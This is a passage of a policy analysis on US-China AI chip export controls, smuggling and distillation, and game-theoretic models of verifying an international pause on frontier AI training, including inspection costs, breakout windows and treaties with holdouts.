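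Beijing also resisted the August 2025 deal to sell the weaker H20 for a share of the revenue. It opened a security investigation into the chip that amounted to an import ban, and it remained unwelcoming when Washington offered the much better H200, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI ascent leaves Trump stark choice*.

The H200 arrangement looked more promising. About ten Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, received American approval, though reports differ on whether each could buy 75,000 or 100,000 chips. Washington took its share through a 25 per cent tariff, charged when the Taiwanese-made chips passed through the United States on their way to China. But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping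 powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported the first deliveries in August. Chinese customs was still blocking licensed chips in mid-September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

Several large internet companies did receive about 10,000 chips each that autumn, and Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia then stopped the shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether they would resume (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

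Beijing's motive is easier to identify. It wants to depend less on American technology. According to a July report in *The Information*, summarised by AsiaOne, officials said that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. This makes a chip bargain awkward to design, because a ceiling on training would restrict the use for which Beijing will still tolerate American chips, while allowing them for running models, which it wants to reserve for Huawei.

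Chinese companies want more chips than their government lets them have. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. At list prices, those orders were worth over $35 billion, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. So the United States has considerable leverage over Chinese companies, but the Chinese government would be the one to sign an agreement.

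A treaty guaranteeing chip deliveries would not move the factories to China, and Beijing would still aim to supply itself. Nvidia's sudden halt gives Chinese officials reason for caution, and Beijing might accept chips under such a treaty if it refused them only because Washington can change its mind.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

A Chinese developer that cannot import chips legally can buy smuggled ones. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) cites reports that smugglers brought between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because smugglers conceal their shipments. American prosecutors have caught some of them, including the $160 million network that Gomes cites, which falsified its shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip,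 that network would have moved roughly 5,000 chips, a small part of even the lower estimates of the total.

Smuggling works, but it is expensive. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for each server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally import. The controls are not the only reason prices rose. CNAS (2026) found that American companies were also short of chips, and that even the old H100 had become more expensive to rent.

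Renting chips abroad is simpler. AI Frontiers describes ByteDance and Alibaba using large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, in data centres owned by others, so the chips never enter China. According to James, each company had to keep most of its H200 allowance outside the mainland anyway. Washington's November 2026 rule now requires a licence for much of this business. Enforcing the rule will take better information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a "Know Your Customer" scheme requiring cloud companies to identify their clients, the US government cannot see how China gets its compute or uses it.

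The table shows how long each of these supplies would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same peak speed.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The $160 million smuggling network | About 5,000 | 19 months |
| One internet company's H200 deliveries | About 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| Huawei's output in 2026, low estimate | 155,000 | 19 days |
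| The most H200s Beijing was reportedly ready to approve | 200,000 | 14 days |
| Huawei's output in 2026, high estimate | 400,000 | 7 days |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 5 days |

Nobody would put a year of Huawei's production into a single cluster, and smugglers sell chips in small lots to many buyers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but it argues that the deciding factor is whether China can bring enough of its compute together. A government that can direct its companies may find it easier to combine their compute than the totals suggest.

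### What a three-month lag shows

The models that Chinese companies publish seem to be less far behind than the chip figures suggest. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which companies offer only as a service. For each open model, it finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337, while the best closed model scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that.

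Other measurements of the lag are a little higher. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret benchmarks are probably the better guide. Raschka adds that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

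Even if Chinese developers were ten months behind, export controls would be unlikely to keep a particular ability away from China for years. So a supplier can't credibly tell Beijing that Chinese developers will never match this year's best model unless they accept its terms.

AI Frontiers reports that 100 of 103 models from Chinese developers in 2024 were trained on American hardware. The lag in Raschka's comparison therefore reflects what China achieves with partial access to American chips, including smuggled and rented ones. Leverage depends on what China would achieve without any, and there is very little evidence about that. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips, announced in April 2026, will eventually provide some.

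A benchmark score also doesn't measure how many people can use a model at once. If two countries have equally good models and each copy can do a day of a programmer's work, the country that can run ten times as many copies can get ten times as much work done. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run race between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for further investment. A developer with too few chips to serve its customers earns less and has less to spend on its next model.

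Waiting three months does not in itself save much compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, a developer that matches a model 93 days late needs a little over a third less compute than the original took. That saving would not make up for a chip shortage as severe as China's.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation explains some of the rest. A developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Its model can then pick up what the stronger model's developers learned through long and expensive experiments. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

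Sources disagree about how much using American models to train Chinese ones has helped China. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers it the main reason the gap between the two countries' models is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

Distillation reduces the need for research more than the need for hardware. The new model still has to be trained, and running it takes as many chips as running any other model of its size. Distillation also requires a stronger model to query, so it can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. American companies could slow it by identifying and blocking suspicious customers, with or without a chip agreement. If a common ceiling stopped the leaders from training larger models, followers would soon have nothing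 new to copy.

### Whether controls waste the leverage they create

American experts draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. One side argues that the controls are destroying the advantage they were meant to protect. When Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, and their money and complaints help Huawei improve its chips and software. Every developer that learns to work with Huawei's Ascend chips makes it easier for the next one to follow. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, said that DeepSeek's models running on Huawei chips would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States, and DeepSeek announced the switch six days later. This side also argues that an embargo wastes leverage because the United States asks for nothing in return.

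The other side answers that China is limited by supply rather than demand. Huawei has more orders than it can fill, so extra customers do little for it until it gets memory and better manufacturing equipment, both of which the United States and its allies restrict. Meanwhile, Nvidia's chips keep improving. Feith estimates that its leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. If that is right, the United States loses nothing by waiting.

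The market share and revenue figures that the first side often cites are weak evidence about compute. Huawei's share of the Chinese market rises whenever Nvidia sells less there, even if Huawei makes no more chips. The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so if Huawei's output grew only as fast as its revenue, by 60 per cent, it would fall further behind. Those who call the gap wide and growing seem to be right, at least until 2028.

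China would give up less by refusing the deal once it could make more of its own chips. Epoch AI expects China's memory production to expand by 2030, leaving chip quality as the main limit on Huawei. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. An offer of American chips would still attract a developer that wanted the best hardware, but China would have far more ordinary chips. An advantage in software is also harder to protect than one in machinery, because Washington can block the sale of a lithography machine but can't stop Chinese engineers from fixing bugs.

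China did not buy the H200 in quantity when sales were permitted, although both sides tend to assume it would buy American chips that way if it could. Beijing decided how much dependence it would accept, so permitting sales did not preserve Chinese dependence as opponents of the controls had hoped. The size of the gap also gave Washington little bargaining power, because a gap helps a supplier only if the other government is willing to close it with imports. The substitution argument is still right that if China ever accepts safeguards in exchange for chips, it will accept more of them before 2030 than afterwards.

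### What importing states can get elsewhere

For most governments, which have no equivalent of Huawei, the easiest alternative to obtain is a free model. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, according to AI Frontiers. A health ministry can download an open model, adapt it to the local language and keep patient data in its own building. Gomes points out that smaller versions run on conventional servers, and that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A country with modest needs may therefore lose little by going without AI chips.

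Free models make chips more valuable to a country with larger needs, because serving a large model to millions of people takes a great many processors. AI Frontiers notes that many Western companies already run Chinese models on American chips. A government could do the same, so adopting a Chinese model would give it no reason to refuse American hardware. Free models do weaken any American offer of models, including the subsidised access that O'Keefe lists among the benefits of Chips for Peace.

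Chinese chips would be a good substitute if China had enough of them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has warned that China is already exporting Huawei chips with DeepSeek's models to developing countries. AI Frontiers replied in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to do so before it could meet demand at home. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Beijing could send a few thousand chips to a country it wanted to impress without much harm to its own companies, but it could not supply 30,000 each to dozens of countries while Alibaba and ByteDance were paying triple prices for Nvidia servers.

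Chinese companies can also sell computing time, so customers don't need to own chips. But some of these companies' capacity abroad consists of American chips they rent in Southeast Asia. An importing state that moved its ministries to a service running on those chips could lose it if the US government decided to cut off access.

Beijing's most direct answer to a scheme like Chips for Peace is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. He presented it partly as a way to give developing countries a fairer share of AI, without making that help conditional on limits on training. Such a body could train officials, help install free models and give its members the say in common standards that many of them feel they lack in Western institutions. This may be worth more than a shipment of chips to a country whose main obstacle is a shortage of engineers, but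 the organisation cannot supply compute that China doesn't have.

American chips add quantity and mature software. With them, a country can run large models for its whole population, let its companies build on those models, and train its own. Gomes stresses that being able to run someone else's model cheaply does not enable a country to train one for its own language and institutions. American suppliers could provide some of this without exporting anything. AI Frontiers recommends renting out chips in American or allied data centres, though a government that cares about independence will value that less than having its own chips.

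Every chip the United States promises to Brazil is one that an American company would have bought. CNAS describes American developers rationing access to their models at busy hours because they could not get enough compute. Recipients know that this shortage makes it harder for the United States to promise a large and lasting supply.

The strongest competition for a chips-for-safeguards deal may come from the United States itself. As long as it offers deals like Qatar's, with no announced limit on training, a rich and friendly government gives up nothing by refusing a limit.

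### Who would accept a ceiling and who would only report

Gomes cites a division of the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited only to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in its public cloud. The offer of chips gives the most leverage over the more ambitious countries of the Compute South. A country such as Malaysia or Brazil has industries that could use tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can't equip a national cloud service, Huawei can't yet fill an order that large, and the United States now requires licences for many sales to both countries. If neither government intends to train a frontier model soon, a ceiling on training compute would rule out little that either had planned. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, the deal would be good for them. A ceiling of 10^24 would still be reasonable for a country that wanted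 to run and adapt existing models, but it would begin to constrain that country's universities and start-ups.

Countries in the Compute Desert could also accept a ceiling, because they have no frontier training to give up. However, a free model on ordinary servers already meets many of their needs. If they had to host permanent inspectors and fill out many forms to get a few hundred chips, some would sensibly decline.

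The Gulf states are harder to persuade. They want chips more than almost anyone, partly to build an AI industry, and a ceiling on training runs would limit that industry to using models developed by others. They can already buy large numbers of chips by making security promises, so reporting is about the most a supplier could expect from them at present. The United States could change that by attaching the same ceiling to all its chip sales, but it would have to turn away some very large orders.

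American allies such as Japan and the Netherlands have nothing to gain from a ceiling either, as long as they can import chips freely. Reporting would be a small burden for them, and they might agree to it for the sake of common rules.

Access to American chips is not worth a ceiling on training runs for China. It can make enough chips for runs of 10^26 FLOP, its government already restricts imports of American chips that come with no limit on training, and a ceiling would rule out the use for which it still lets some in. A reporting rule might be worth accepting in exchange for hardware better than the H200, though it would require giving foreigners information that Beijing considers sensitive. If China ever accepts a ceiling, it will be for what the United States gives up in return, with chips as a supplement.

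## Whether China and the United States would both join

China and the United States would each have to prefer signing an agreement to continuing the race. After signing, each would also have to prefer keeping the agreement to secretly breaking it.

China and the United States might both sign a ban without inspections because each could ignore it at little risk, but for the same reason neither would believe that the other was complying. If foreign inspectors were in every data centre, the two countries would gain little by cheating, but either might then refuse to sign.

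Detecting a violation is also only part of deterring it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and from having countermeasures ready in time. In the early 1990s, inspectors succeeded in collecting information about North Korea, but other governments found no response that worked.

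### Inspection that reassures can also expose

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who attributed the NPT to superpower collusion, argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security, according to Gan's summary. An agreement requires enough openness for each side to believe the other is complying, but a state will allow only so much before it feels exposed to attack. If the agreement requires more openness than the states will allow, they can't agree, even if both would gain from a limit and neither plans to cheat.

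If American inspectors had to confirm that a Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips was only running finished models, they would learn where the building is, where its power lines enter and how quickly its operators can move work elsewhere. This information would help the United States in a war if the Chinese army used the cluster. Chinese inspectors in Virginia would learn the same things about American companies' data centers.

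The risk of attack is probably smaller for data centres than for missiles, because satellites can already find the largest sites and a nuclear power that lost its data centres could still retaliate. The risk of theft is greater than for missiles, because an inspector can remember an algorithm. Verification methods that reveal less would therefore help an AI treaty more than extra inspectors would. A power meter, or a chip that signs a count of its operations, gives the other side much of what it needs to check a ceiling on computation without showing it the code, though these methods do not hide the cluster's location.

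### A model of signing and complying

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put both tests into one model in November 2026. A leading country and a follower six months behind it consider pausing AI development for 36 months while they continue safety research. Each then either complies or secretly advances. The payoffs are the same for both countries:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
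| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures are based on assumed values and probabilities. A country values its survival at 1 and full control over advanced AI at another 4, and it expects half of that control unless one side breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual compliance is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

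Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1.0. Inspections turn a breakout into a gamble. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the racing payoff. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the probability *p* of timely detection satisfies

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5

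which requires *p* to be about 32 per cent or more. Inspectors do not need to be nearly certain of catching a breakout, because a cheat who fails loses so much.

The probability depends on how intensively the inspectors look and how long they have. If they would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, and the response window is *w* months, then *p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*). Compliance therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Signing sets an upper limit, because inspections cost each country 27*m* and the agreement is worth only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 more than the race. The agreement can work only if

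0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 1.5/27

The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of inspections strong enough to deter cheating would outweigh the agreement's benefits.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan's follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind. It makes 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. In a simplified version of the model, with *G* for the gap, *a* for the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* for the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning, the catch-up time is

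*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

If the follower learns about four times as much from the leader as from its own research, *T* is twice the original lead.

Twelve months is comfortably more than 6.89. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so that their compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more compute behind it and catches up sooner:

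| Month of the pause | Response window | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for adequate inspections. Neither has broken a rule by then, and the visible gap between their models is the same as on the first day.

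Gan calls the values illustrative and says that no evidence guides the numbers for survival and control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The date also changes greatly with the assumptions. It becomes month 31.8 if inspections use half the resources, and the agreement never starts if they use twice as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date is month 10.9. Coe and Vaynman's problem makes the figure for inspections especially doubtful, because Gan counts only the resources they use and leaves out the danger of exposure.

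In the model, if inspections were only just strong enough to deter a breakout, a government that tried one anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. But in his simulation, when a follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6.

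The agreement works only if both governments think a race is dangerous enough to avoid, but not so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to start one. In the game, a race carries a 40 per cent risk, compared with 80 per cent in Gan's main simulation. At 80 per cent, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than start a race, so its threat to restart is not believable and inspections do not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

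In all of Gan's variations, the window shrinks as compute grows and is shorter between countries with similar compute. In his main example, the follower does its own research as if it had 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. With about 7 per cent, the agreement lasts until month 8.0, and with about 18 per cent, until month 2.5. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that China has received about 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States since 2022. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gan's main example overstates how long an agreement between these two countries would last.

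### Adding chips as payment

Gan's model does not include payment in chips, so the following extension is not his. Suppose the agreement gives the follower access to chips while it complies, and the leader loses nothing by supplying them. Suppose this access is worth 0.3 to the follower, a fifth of what it gains from the agreement in the original model. The leader will still pay for the same amount of inspection, and the result depends on what happens to the chips after a breakout.

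The last three columns of the table show how long the agreement could last with Gan's main follower and with followers that have half or all of the leader's compute. These last two followers are also six months behind the leader but learn nothing from it.

| Chip access after a breakout | Detection needed | Window needed | Main follower | Half the compute | Equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
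| No chips in the deal | 32% | 6.9 months | Month 19 | Never starts | Never starts |
| Kept even if caught | 32% | 6.9 months | Month 19 | Never starts | Never starts |
| Kept unless caught in time | 28% | 5.9 months | Month 23 | Under a month | Never starts |
| Lost after any breakout | 18% | 3.6 months | Month 32 | Month 10 | Month 4 |

If the follower keeps the chips whatever it does, they make signing more attractive but don't encourage it to comply, because they are worth as much to a cheat as to an honest member. If it loses them after any breakout, the window it needs shrinks by almost half. Suppliers must therefore be able to end access even when they discover a breakout too late to stop it, which favours rented compute and short licences over outright sales.

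Gan finds that a follower six months behind the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader. In that case, an agreement is possible only with revocable access, and only for four months. This is a problem for any agreement that trades chips for compliance, because each delivery brings the follower's compute closer to the leader's. The chips give the follower more reason to comply, but they also shorten the time available to stop a breakout. Supplying chips with slow connections between them, or a service that only runs finished models, would keep more of the benefit and do less of the harm.

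Supplying the chips could also make the leader less likely to comply. If it lowers the leader's payoff by more than about 0.24, complying becomes so much less attractive that the leader would need closer monitoring than it is willing to pay for, and the agreement fails. The loss to the United States might be small if it sold the chips at a profit, but could be much larger if they strengthened a rival's army.

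The figure of 0.3 is invented, like Gan's own, and may be too high for Beijing. The Chinese government let hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s sit in Hong Kong. If it does not value access to American chips, the offer gives it no incentive to join, and the first row of the table applies.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became a regular subject of their talks. At the May summit in Beijing, they set up a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods". According to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this left out advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

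In September, the two countries discussed AI as well as trade at their economic consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the exchanges on AI were candid and constructive. Days later, at the White House, the two presidents set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough for the channel. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

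The White House had promised the next exchange by November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share methods of testing models. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. News reports from Shenzhen do not mention a separate session, though officials may have held one without announcing it.

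According to Bessent, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first part of his account is broader than the second, since most military decisions are not major ones. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The pledge was easy to sign and would be hard to enforce because nobody inspects command posts to see whether an officer or a program chose the target.

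None of this limits training or trades anything for chips. The incident channel could still help a later agreement by settling suspicions quickly, though it is unlikely to reveal a breakout, since the government responsible would have little reason to report it. In Gan's model, each month the leader needs to respond shortens the agreement by about four months, so it would help if officials already knew whom to call.

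Chinese leaders have spoken more warmly about common rules than American leaders have. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not describe any safety mechanism agreed between the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A country that is behind has an interest in rules that would slow the country ahead, so an American negotiator would want to see which inspectors Beijing would admit before giving the speeches much weight.

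Beijing wants to prevent new chip controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) lists this among its aims in May and describes its wider approach as buying time and strategic space. Refusing the H200 is consistent with this. China is building its own chip industry and has little use for the second-best American chip, but it suffers if Washington restricts manufacturing equipment, memory or compute rented abroad. Washington tightened the rules on rented compute in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

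Beijing would probably value relief from export controls on chipmaking technology most. This is also the worst concession to offer in a chip bargain, because nobody can withdraw it once the factories are running.

### Whether Washington would bind itself

The American government has clearly said that it does not want international limits. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, supported dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Later, in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

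An administration that dislikes global institutions can still sign a narrow agreement with one rival. Bessent argued in November that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But he also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A limit on training would affect that lead, unlike a promise about who gives the order to fire, because the country that is ahead gives up more by stopping.

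At home, the US administration relies on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord contains no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. Reuters reported in early December that the companies had until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

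Gan's companion paper explains why audits alone would not slow the companies down. A company that passes its audit still gains just as much by arriving before its competitors, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In an example with three companies, the race from automated programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists takes 18 months. It would take 69 months if one rule set the research effort of all three. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, while the common rule on research would reduce it to 4 per cent. The incentive to race is real enough, but these percentages are illustrative, like those in the international model.

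The Accord is weak evidence of American restraint for a foreign government. China could not rely on a promise that companies made to their own president, who could drop it. The audits might still help later by producing records and trained auditors that international inspectors could use. That would make it easier for Washington to accept reporting. A ceiling would need a law or a treaty, and no American official has proposed either.

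### Starting with the allies

O'Keefe would begin with the United States and its democratic allies. He expects they may want to formalise their cooperation on export controls, with procedures that restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. The group could admit others later. He wrote in 2024 that China had shown some openness to preventing a catastrophe, and that governments might one day have to build institutions with ideological rivals, as they did in the Cold War.

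The great advantage of this route is that it could start soon. The allies can register chips, report large runs and test models without waiting for Beijing, because none of these safeguards stops them from developing AI. They would also learn whether the inspections work while mistakes would still do little harm.

If only the allies accept a ceiling, however, they restrain themselves while China continues. In Gan's simulations of several such scenarios, the chance that either side causes a catastrophe is 80 per cent when both race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent from a mutual pause of the same length. But by then the follower has caught up, so the leader cannot wait any longer. A mutual pause can continue, which reduces the chance to 7 per cent after 24 months.

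Gentler limits on the leader can increase the global chance of catastrophe. A rule that slows development just enough to hold the monthly risk at a fixed level raises the chance from 80 to 97 per cent, because most of the delay comes near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the less careful follower has time to catch up. Limiting research to 5 per cent of compute throughout, with a quarter of compute for safety, reduces the chance to 41 per cent.

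All these results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for instance by a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, the chance is still 94 per cent with the leader's 12-month pause and 79 per cent even with the mutual 24-month pause, because the follower eventually finishes its own dangerous development. An allied ceiling therefore depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else, which fits poorly with the cooperative intent of O'Keefe's proposal.

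The allies could use the time before a wider agreement to lengthen the response window. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Protecting algorithms and model weights may therefore help a future agreement as much as further chip controls would, and it would give Beijing less cause for complaint. It makes sense to start security and reporting measures within an alliance, but not a ceiling.

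### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, would begin with the United States and China. Gan describes its 2026 proposal, Plan A, as a scenario in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute and opens its research to the other, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

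This route deals directly with the two governments whose restraint matters most. Gan cites earlier research on international cooperation finding that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large common stake. With only two parties, each can also respond to the other's cheating without waiting for a vote. In exchange for accepting a ceiling, China would get an end to American frontier training, which is worth far more to it than H200 chips.

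Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that Gan's main example allows. He does not conclude that the plan would fail, but it would need cheaper inspections, a faster response or other terms that keep it going. For example, both sides could commit to equal safety research and verify it. This would make cooperation safer and extend the limit in his example to 25.5 months, which is still less than half of Plan A's pause.

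Six years of cooperation before the pause could also make the two countries more alike, especially if they open their research to each other and China imports more chips. If they have equal compute and equally capable models, a country that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so an agreement works only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes a lead equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if a six-month lead is enough.

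In Gan's model, the window shrinks because both sides keep installing chips during the pause. The two governments could slow or stop this by capping the number of chips able to train large models, and inspectors who were already counting chips could check the cap. But such a cap rules out offering China chips of that kind, so a stronger pause leaves suppliers with less of the original bargain to offer. Each government would instead accept limits in exchange for the other's.

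Neither government is close to signing. The safety dialogue has no agreed limits to discuss, chip controls are outside the trade talks, and the American president rejects global rules. Plan A, however, allows until 2029, after the next American presidential election. Third countries would also object that the two powers were stopping everyone else from advancing, as the superpowers did with the NPT. They would have more reason to accept the deal if the ceiling also applied to the two powers and if chips for running models were easy to obtain. The original bargain of chip access in exchange for safeguards still makes sense for these countries.

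### Containing the countries that refuse

Even an agreement between China and the United States would leave some countries outside it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the 2025 draft treaty, argues that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls chips, chip factories and cloud computing. The team still considers holdouts a serious danger because it believes a single reckless project could kill everyone.

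A holdout can do damage without building such a system. Researchers may move there from member states, and a member might secretly do forbidden work on the holdout's territory. The holdout's scientists could find methods that need fewer chips. Its companies, free of safety costs, could take customers from companies inside the coalition, which would then lobby their own governments to leave. Members also have to watch each holdout, which is most expensive for the first members because they have many outsiders to watch and few countries to share the work.

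The team therefore wants to reward countries for joining and penalise them for refusing. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones money and technical support. Former AI developers would get funded positions in safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. Members would refuse to sell chips to countries outside the coalition and would ban imports of those countries' AI services. A holdout that moved towards superintelligence would face the draft treaty's escalating measures, up to the use of force. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and could still face the same measures afterwards.

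Offering access to a shared cluster is a good choice because that access is easier to withdraw than chips a state owns and, by the reasoning above, does more to promote compliance. The import ban is also useful, for the same reason as the ban Trager and colleagues propose.

The historical examples are less encouraging. The team cites North Korea and Iran to show how other countries can respond to a state that seeks forbidden technology. But North Korea built the bomb despite crippling sanctions, and Iran's programme survived repeated sabotage. One or two failures were tolerable under the NPT because a few extra nuclear states did not destroy the world, but that record should not reassure a coalition that believes a single failure would be fatal. The team's better argument is that hardly any country could make its own advanced AI chips if the United States, China and their partners refused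 to sell them, whereas North Korea could make its own plutonium.

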